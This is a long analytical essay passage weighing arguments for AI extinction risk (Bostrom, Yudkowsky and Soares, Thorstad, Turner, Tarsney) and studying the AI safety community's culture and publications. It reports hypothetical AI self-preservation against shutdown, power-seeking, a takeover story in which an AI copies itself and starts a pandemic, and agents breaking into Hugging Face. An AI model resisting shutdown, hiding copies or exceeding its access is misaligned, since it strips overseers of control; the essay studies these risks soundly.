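According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for a wide range of goals. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates pi, for example, will produce fewer digits if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, and more if it gets extra computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct. Bostrom points out that most people file a tax return, though nobody would say they have a drive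 to do it.

Even a modest goal might not limit what a machine does. Suppose it only has to make 32 paperclips. Afterwards, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop unless checking has some downside for it.

Bostrom argues for unlimited expansion mainly for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and already has the technology to expand using few resources. He says an agent competing with others of similar power may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would change its behaviour.

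He also warns against trusting a machine just because it has behaved well. If it cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal, it will stop when it can achieve that goal better by other means. Testing a weak system may therefore reveal little about how a strong one would behave.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the starkest recent version of the argument in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) examines their reasoning in detail.

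Engineers "grow" modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody can read those numbers to find out what it will do in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. But what it wants may not be what its trainers rewarded. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and had children, but many people now crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally unplanned aims, and they think keeping people alive would hardly ever be the most efficient way to achieve them. They compare the resulting conflict to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

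Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets one chance to get alignment right. Engineers usually learn from failures, but every AI that people can safely study is too weak to kill them all. Nobody can therefore test an alignment method on a system that could, just as tests on Earth can't fully prepare a spacecraft for Mars. If the method fails on such a system, no one will be left to improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to shut down research towards superintelligence and monitor anyone who has more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

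### What reviewers objected to

Many reviewers who share Yudkowsky's fear of AI are less certain than he is. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that the man had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Scott Alexander recommended the book, but wrote in *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, including himself, are uncertain and confused.

Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the first, he objects that natural selection had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and change course. He also thinks AI might help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI clever enough to work out how to align a superintelligence would be too dangerous to trust, but Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system capable enough to help and safe enough to use.

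On the other two questions, Kraus looks at the book's story of an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Sable is clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus finds it implausible that its makers do no serious safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI might be behind the disaster. He adds that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes, for example with better security at laboratories or with cheap AI systems that read everything a more powerful one writes.

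Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in the definition of intelligence. This is fair as a warning. If we define a superintelligence as something that can outwit everyone at everything, it follows that it would win, but we still do not know whether anyone can build one or how much laboratory work it would need to do before it could win.

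Collier (2025), a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *More Was Possible*. She argues that humanity has only one chance if AI jumps suddenly from harmless to overwhelming, but that the book barely defends this assumption. If progress is more gradual, each system gives useful information about the next. She adds that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand, so it is hard to believe that the way engineers grow today's systems convinced him. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she withdrew some of her wording about a runaway explosion but repeated that the scenario needs a radical break between the first dangerous system and those before it.

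Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, defends the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that work on today's systems is relevant but insufficient, and that slower progress would help only as much as having ten years instead of one would help alchemists make gold. MacAskill replied by asking how anyone could be so confident that the work will be insufficient, especially if AI does much of it. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and favours trying many partial remedies at once.

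Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could take over, and people will have to rely on methods they have never tried on anything so powerful. But if the previous system was nearly as capable, those methods will have passed a demanding test. Gradual progress therefore undermines the claim that extinction is almost certain, but it still leaves a risk that most people would consider intolerable in any other technology.

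### How much power would AI seek?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims which people often treat as one.

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would try to get power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would try to get so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future permanently and catastrophically.

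Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, weak instrumental convergence, but the argument for extinction needs the third. To illustrate the difference, Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world.

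The usual way to close the gap is to say that AI will be misaligned, and Thorstad agrees that it probably will be, to some degree. But an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, and it would not disempower people to make them drink more. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so much that this harm hardly matters.

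Researchers have seen AI learn the wrong goal. One system, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

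That conversation is weak evidence. As Thorstad himself notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would not announce it, so safe and dangerous systems might give the same answer. Better evidence comes from how AI behaves when it has a task and the means to act. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so regardless of whatever they could have said about the ethics of hacking. But a break-in during a test falls far short of an attempt to rule the world. Such cases show that a good grasp of ethics is not enough to make AI behave well, but they do not establish Thorstad's third claim.

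### A theorem about being switched off

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, final version 2021). They study idealised agents that receive a reward for each state of the world they are in and always act to get as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and stay there forever. If someone switches it off, it ends up in the "off" state. If it stays on, it can choose any of the other three. Because it will spend unlimited time in its final state, only the reward there matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. In 6 of them, the "off" state has the highest reward, so the agent prefers to be switched off. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the total, it prefers to stay on. If staying on led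 to 99 possible end states instead of three, and rewards were again assigned at random, the agent would prefer to stay on 99% of the time.

Staying on is usually better for the agent in this example because it leaves more places to go. The agent does not fear death, and nobody gave it a goal that mentions survival. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take any set of rewards, consider every way of reshuffling them among the states, and show that at least as many favour the option with more end states as favour the one with fewer. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the normal score.

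They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible rewards. It is not true by definition that agents would seek power in this sense, because gaining power can delay an agent in reaching its goal. Turner's later work *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample, a small environment in which the step that gives an agent more power is the best one for only a third of randomly drawn rewards.

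Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has limits. It applies to agents that act perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, and real systems rarely act perfectly. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards instead of drawing them at random. They conjecture that agents that act perfectly would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when gaining power means taking it from others.

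### Why the theorem does not predict a takeover

Thorstad first objects that an agent can avoid being switched off without trying to disempower humanity. In the theorem, power means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save the whales.

He then supposes that engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a place an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine possible end states and the rest of the world has three, the same counting shows that an agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland nine times in twelve. By that reasoning, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that the nine states are really much the same and that a clever agent would treat them as one, but this concedes that counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent will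 do.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about the goals an AI will actually have from the share of possible goals that favour staying on, because companies train AI towards some goals and away from others. He gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs to cross the road. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of reshuffling his values would make him a criminal. But adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one, because he helps her out of values that come from his upbringing and his capacity to learn.

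I find no easy answer to this in the theorem, and Turner and colleagues' remark about designers concedes part of it.

But Thorstad also assumes that a superintelligence would learn enough about morality to conclude that letting people switch it off is better than disempowering them. His opponents disagree because, according to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could reach that conclusion and not care. Neither the theorem nor the story of the old lady can show whether training gives real AI systems good values or only knowledge of what people value.

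### When power-seeking is predictable

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea. It measures an agent's power by the range of results the agent could bring about, counting gambles as well as certainties. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. It will almost certainly take an option that widens its range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does. Survival nearly always counts as a gain in power, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

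In most real choices, though, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. A version of his example with four possible outcomes shows why. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and gives each of the others a one-in-six chance. The table gives the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

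| Agent | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes three outcomes equally and dislikes one | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please agent should choose A and the hard-to-please agent should choose B. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we cannot say which kind of power it will find more useful.

The exception is an agent that has a good chance of absolute power, or something close to it. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would appeal to it whatever its goals, unless its situation was already very good or the attempt required it to give up a lot. In a world with many powerful agents, where grabbing power is risky and rarely succeeds, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI will do.

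The fear of power-seeking therefore depends heavily on the fear of an intelligence explosion. The prediction is most reliable if one system gets far ahead of everyone else, which is also the case in which Bostrom expected unlimited expansion. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure whether alignment will be difficult.

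Seeking power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so polite that they would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People and AI systems would be rivals for power if they wanted incompatible things and neither would give way.

### Could people prevent a takeover?

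Other critics accept that a superintelligence might be dangerous but think people could deal with it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs two such arguments from newspapers, interviews and essays, along with the charge that fear of advanced AI distracts from present harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

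The argument from human frailty is that AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, greedy, short-sighted or malicious. On this view, we already have good reasons to guard against these failings, so we do not need to spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human error would make AI much safer, but they reject the conclusion. Several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could count this as human frailty too, but if every possible disaster counts, the argument is no longer useful for deciding what to do. Researchers would also still have to study the possible disasters to learn which mistakes would be fatal.

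The other argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three colleagues argue that until machines ran the whole economy, a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked whether, if an AI tried to wipe people out, they wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

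Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once someone has built a superintelligence. They argue that it could persuade people to help it, hack into the systems it needed and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This is a good argument if the machine is better than people at almost everything, as their definition requires. It is less persuasive for the first system to become somewhat more capable than people, which might still depend on human workers and make mistakes.

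They consider the earlier checkpoint, before anyone builds a superintelligence, more promising. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and AI companies have strong reasons to play down the danger. None of the leading laboratories joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with Pinker that the best plan is not to build the machine, but they disagree with him about whether people will manage this without a treaty.

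### Whose values?

Tarsney describes alignment as making sure that AI agents "want what we want them to want", which leaves open who "we" are. Thorstad quotes two other definitions, which differ on this. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable "from a human perspective". Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that results from problems with an AI's objectives. If an AI obeys a dictator's order to crush all opposition, its behaviour is not misaligned by Carlsmith's definition. Ngo and Bales's definition is harder to apply, because most people would call the result undesirable but the dictator and his victims share no single human perspective.

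This objection does little to weaken the fear of extinction, since almost nobody wants everyone to die, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that solving alignment would make advanced AI safe. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that this is the main criticism from the scientist Michael Nielsen, who recommends the book. He thinks even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would be extremely destabilising at best and fatal at worst. MacAskill also lists coups and the concentration of power among the dangers that would remain, and warns against reducing the risk of an AI takeover in ways that make these dangers worse. If a company solved the technical problem, its machine would do what the company wanted, and everyone else would depend on the company's intentions being good.

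## Fieldwork, testimony and publication data: how the communities work

Anyone who takes the case for fearing advanced AI partly on trust needs to know how these communities recruit people, share ideas and treat dissent. Researchers have studied this through interviews, documents and publication records, and insiders and people close to the communities have written about their own experience.

### How people enter the field

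Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began looking at AI safety in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it through his FTX Future Fund. She had known people in the field for years as a close-knit group on the margins of academia. She told Hendrix (2024), in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she expected the money to spread their ideas much more widely.

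Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues (2024) published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in *First Monday*, in the same special issue as the TESCREAL paper. They examined four places where the AI safety community develops its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argued that the group's moral convictions and factual claims have fused, so anyone evaluating the claims also needs to understand the culture.

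Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Ahmed gave more detail in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. Recruits tend to come from computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy, and they read the same few books by Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. They meet mentors and employers through campus groups, fellowships and short training courses, many of them funded by effective altruist donors. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists jobs at AI companies and in government, and recommends causes that are important, tractable and neglected, though Ahmed points out that AI safety is no longer neglected.

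Not everyone who enters this way accepts the whole philosophy. Ahmed met people in effective altruism T-shirts who told her they did not really identify with the movement but liked the community. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a term off teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money. She found most of the people she interviewed very earnest. She also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that the movement shows the public its less controversial causes, such as animal welfare, while its core cares more about contested ones such as AI. Ahmed says she is still asking whether recruits notice the difference.

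Prizes are a good test of how open the community is. In September 2022, two months before it collapsed along with FTX, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its managers' estimates of the danger from AI. This suggests openness, since people with closed minds do not usually offer money to be proved wrong. But the fund chose the question and would have judged the answers, and a critic who thought it meaningless to put probabilities on such dangers would have had trouble entering.

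The study cannot show that AI safety is unusually inward-looking. Shared books, job boards and friendships are normal in most academic fields, and Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left other communities, including AI ethics, out of their analysis. Ahmed's complaint that safety researchers build on one another's unreviewed posts is fair, but her own paper did not face hostile reviewers either. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors of the journal issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers, after other venues had turned some of the work away as too negative.

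The phrase "one community" can also suggest more agreement than there is, since people who read the same work can still differ about what will go wrong and what to do about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement among them than outsiders might assume.

### Research outside the journals

Much AI safety research first appears on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how this happened. Transformer, which covers AI policy, had little to gain from the criticism, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also a large funder of AI safety.

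The researchers it interviewed mostly blame the pace of AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT write their reviews. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now rely on preprints.

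Other reasons are harder to defend. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that when he asks safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual places, they say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they do not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they are too busy. Researchers must win "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

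Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims from its overseers. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of these studies, and nearly all of them already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compare this to the 1970s, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the apes' signs.

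*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. One person read all ten, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not check ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, and they may do no better.

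Insularity can also lead people to understate the danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A safety researcher at an AI company may therefore have friends who expect disaster and an employer who would prefer not to publish bad news. Outside readers can correct for either pressure, but correcting for both is hard without independent checks.

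### Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk"

The best-known account of pressure on critics comes from two people who worked on existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer, who also described the draft IQ scoring at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge. In their December 2021 paper, "Democratising Risk", they agreed that studying global catastrophes was vital but thought the field's methods were not good enough.

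Cremer and Kemp called the dominant framework for studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach", which they described as a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. They objected mainly that it builds one group's ideal future into the definition of disaster, as Bostrom did when he counted a "crunch" as an existential risk. Most people have never been asked whether they share this ideal, though decisions based on it could affect everyone. Cremer and Kemp also feared that a belief that everything is at stake could justify dangerous measures, such as global surveillance.

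They proposed separating the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which future would be best, bringing in more disciplines and moral outlooks, and giving the public a say in which risks to run. When Cremer announced the paper on the effective altruists' forum, she also called on the movement to break up its large funding bodies, depend less on technology billionaires, protect whistleblowers, pay for critical work, and open its leaders' meetings and grant decisions to scrutiny.

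More than twenty people had read drafts of the paper, and the published version was the twenty-eighth. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers improved the arguments while disagreeing with them. Others accused the two of bad faith, and some tried to stop publication. According to Cremer, senior scholars told them in private that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding from effective altruist sources. Some who wanted to block the paper also insisted that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or was not dominant.

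This is testimony from one side, and Cremer did not name the reviewers. She wrote that the best predictor of a hostile reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism. That may show bias, but people who know a subject well and hold the view under attack would be the most likely to find fault with the paper even if they judged it fairly. The attempts to block publication are more serious, because they were based on a worry about donors rather than an objection to the paper's argument. Cremer said she did not know whether the worry was justified, so her account is evidence that researchers feared their funders, not that funders punished anyone. Fear alone can keep people quiet, though, and she reported that other members agreed with the criticism but did not want their names attached to it.

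MacAskill replied in the discussion that it pained him to hear what had happened, and he offered to help fund "red team" work that attacked the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism. In 2022 the movement took the unusual step of holding a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself. But the contest did not change who controls the money, as Cremer had asked.

### Rao's view from next door

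Venkatesh Rao has watched the rationalists for nearly twenty years. He started his blog Ribbonfarm at about the same time as Overcoming Bias began, shared many of its readers and made friends with several insiders. Scott Alexander once drew a map of the surrounding blogs and placed Ribbonfarm in a corner for "postrationalists". Rao mostly kept his disagreements to teasing and private conversation until 17 September 2026, when he published an essay that said the rationalists had become too powerful to ignore.

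Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, groups effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry together as the "EA formation". He thinks arguments about who belongs to it are pointless, since what matters is whether its methods have shaped how a person thinks and acts. He worries that it combines very abstract moral reasoning, little informed by experience, with a strong urge to act on the conclusions, though he does not consider its aims malign.

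The essay's most useful point is its distinction between two kinds of doubt. A person can doubt a number within a model, and say 60% instead of 80%, or doubt the model itself, because people from another discipline or moral tradition may notice something it can't represent. Rao thinks the people in the formation are very good at the first kind and bad at the second, so they give modest-looking probabilities without examining their basic assumptions about which futures matter and who should set priorities.

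Thorstad's point about background risk fits this description well, because the estimates he corrected had left it out. But Thorstad did some of this work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruist donors supported. Members who "get off the crazy train" also doubt the model.

Rao's long acquaintance with the community makes him a better witness than a reporter who visits for a week. It also means he is generalising from the people he knows, and his label covers so many people that almost any trait will fit some of them. He describes a habit of mind that readers can look for in a particular argument, but does not show how common it is.

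### The charge of cult-like behaviour

Some critics make the much harsher accusation that the communities are a cult or produce cults. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of alignment researchers as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". In some circles, members live with, work with and date one another, so someone who leaves a job may also lose their home and friends.

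Two former insiders published detailed accounts of psychological harm in October 2021. Zoe Curzi had worked at Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation with ties to both communities, where staff did long and intimate psychological exercises on one another. She described growing fear and hostility between groups of colleagues, and trauma symptoms that continued after she left. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, wrote on LessWrong that she had suffered a psychotic breakdown in 2017. She blamed it partly on the secrecy around her work and on constant talk of AI destroying the world. Alexander, a psychiatrist, disputed her explanation and put more weight on a separate group she had been close to.

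Reporters took up these stories after the collapse of FTX. In February 2023 *Time* reported that seven women connected to effective altruism described sexual misconduct ranging from harassment to assault. A month later Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote about Taylor and about others in the same social scene who had breakdowns or alleged abuse. These are mostly personal accounts, which courts have not examined, but several people described similar problems: powerful men who were employers, landlords and partners at the same time, and few places to complain outside the community.

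The worst case is the Zizians, a small group around the blogger Jack LaSota, who wrote under the name Ziz. LaSota came to the Bay Area hoping to work on AI safety and attended rationalist workshops, then turned against the community's main organisations. LaSota's writing combined radical veganism, a theory that the two halves of the brain can be different people, and a version of the rationalists' decision theory in which one should never give in to a threat. In November 2019 police arrested four masked members of the group for blocking the entrance to a retreat centre where rationalists were meeting.

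Authorities have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Four of the dead were a California landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania whose daughter was associated with the group, and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. The other two were associates of the group, one shot by the landlord during an earlier attack on him and the other killed in the gunfight with the Border Patrol. Prosecutors charged some of the group's other associates with murder. Police arrested LaSota in February 2025 on trespassing and gun charges, not for any of the killings.

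Rationalists had already barred Ziz from events and warned one another about the group online. Some of them think the group was more than an unlucky accident. In 2025 Ozy Brennan, who defended the communities against the TESCREAL charge, published "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" in *Asterisk*. Brennan argued that the Sequences attract people who hope someone can teach them a far better way to think, which leaves some of them open to a leader who claims to have found one. Brennan wrote that trouble was more likely in groups that cut themselves off from outsiders, believed the fate of the world depended on them, and spent their days analysing one another's minds.

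People outside rationalist circles have also turned to violence over AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack that it traces to the same "doomer" writing that inspired the founding of OpenAI. AI safety insiders condemned the attack, while some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

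### What a few severe cases can show

To tell whether a community causes psychosis in its members, one needs to know how many would have fallen ill anyway. Psychiatrists typically find 25 to 30 new cases of psychotic illness a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 13 members of a community of 5,000 would fall ill over ten years. The expected number is probably higher, because the members are young and psychosis often begins in early adulthood. For an organisation with 50 staff, the expected number over five years is about 0.07, so even one case would be surprising and three would be alarming.

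The same three breakdowns can therefore be strong evidence about one workplace but almost none about a movement. Choosing the workplace afterwards can also mislead, because among dozens of small organisations and shared houses, one or two will have a run of bad luck, and those are the ones people write about. Curzi's and Taylor's accounts are valuable mainly because they describe how the harm came about, through secrecy, isolation and supervisors who had access to people's private thoughts. A reader can check whether another organisation works the same way without knowing any breakdown rates.

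The six deaths connected to the Zizians likewise count as one case, since they all involve a single group. The animal rights and anti-abortion movements have also had killers or bombers on their fringes, and few people judge those causes by them. But it matters that the Zizians took some of their reasoning from rationalist ideas. People who believe that the stakes are enormous and that ordinary rules are for those who cannot think clearly lack two of the usual restraints on violence. Most rationalists hold some version of the first belief and do not act on it violently, so that belief alone cannot explain the killings.

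"Cult" is a poor description of the whole movement. Cults usually have a leader whom members may not contradict, but Clara Collier criticised Yudkowsky's book in public, and readers of the effective altruists' forum heavily upvoted an attack on a statement by one of the movement's central institutions. The word fits some of the small groups much better, though whether a group is a cult has no bearing on what AI will do.

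### How often safety and ethics researchers write together

Publication records avoid some of the problems of testimony because they cover thousands of people who did not choose to tell their story. They also supply the comparison that Ahmed's study lacks. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% both.

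They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Their figures for each camp imply that, out of 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If the authors had picked their partners at random, about half of the collaborations would have been between the camps.

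But these numbers add up only if the calculation leaves out authors whose work used both vocabularies. Those authors are 51% of the network, so the 83.1% describes only the other half. A single stray term was enough to class a paper as mixed, so many of the excluded authors may belong firmly to one camp. Even so, the field is less divided than "over 80%" suggests, because half of its regular authors use both sets of terms.

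Roytburg and Miller also say that the links between the camps are fragile because they depend on a few well-connected authors. They measured this by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. They then shuffled the labels at random and measured again to see what would happen by chance.

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
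| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The dependence on a few people is almost as strong when the labels are meaningless, so it mostly reflects scientific collaboration in general, where a few prolific authors connect everyone else. The last row is better evidence of a divide, because people in different camps are somewhat harder to reach from one another than chance would predict.

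The study also suggests that AI safety is not uniquely closed. Of the collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. However, co-authorship does not show who reads whom, and data from conference papers leave out the forum posts in which safety researchers do much of their arguing.

### What AI safety researchers publish

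In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers to test whether AI safety means preventing human extinction, as people outside the field often assume. They searched two large databases up to 1 November 2023 for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and followed the references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383 after reading them.

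Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest of their eight groups concerned errors caused by noise and outliers, such as misclassifying a blurred image. Other common topics were badly specified requirements and the difficulty of monitoring opaque systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and it included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and that people who doubt the extinction scenarios have good reason to take part in it.

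The search method made this result more likely. Searching for "robust" brings in papers by many engineers who have never thought about superintelligence, and the search left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the fear of extinction is strongest. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. Their review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it doesn't measure how much the people Ahmed studied care about the risk of extinction.

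*Whose Safety?* defines safety more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and catastrophic dangers, and uses a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. By this count, safety papers grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers by 1,282 to 1,213. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from those six years were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of AI. Interpretability, alignment training and attempts to make models misbehave made up 72%.

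The figure of 28 describes what researchers work on but not their motives. Each paper was counted under one main topic, and someone who fears a takeover may well study interpretability in the hope of catching a deceptive system. The count does show that a person who goes to these conferences for evidence about AI takeovers will find very little.

The same study found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that no safety abstract mentioned Black communities. This contrast comes partly from the study's definitions, which place most work on social bias under ethics. The study therefore also examined how papers focused on race described racial harm, regardless of their category. Only 3 of 254 described it in terms of safety. Some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures, such as filters for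 toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English.

The size and character of AI safety depend heavily on who defines the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that standard, most AI ethics would be AI safety. They argue that this definition, though appealing, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

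The boundary may be getting less sharp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, this time including work from 35 safety organisations. Ethics papers focused on injustice and existing harms, and safety papers on what models can do and how they might go wrong. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems, unreliable tests and weak governance. The wording of titles and abstracts in the two fields has grown more alike over the years, with safety moving towards ethics more than the reverse. This may partly reflect real agreement, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that some of it may come from researchers in both fields using the same AI tools to write.

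## Evidence from funding: did the movement help build what it fears?

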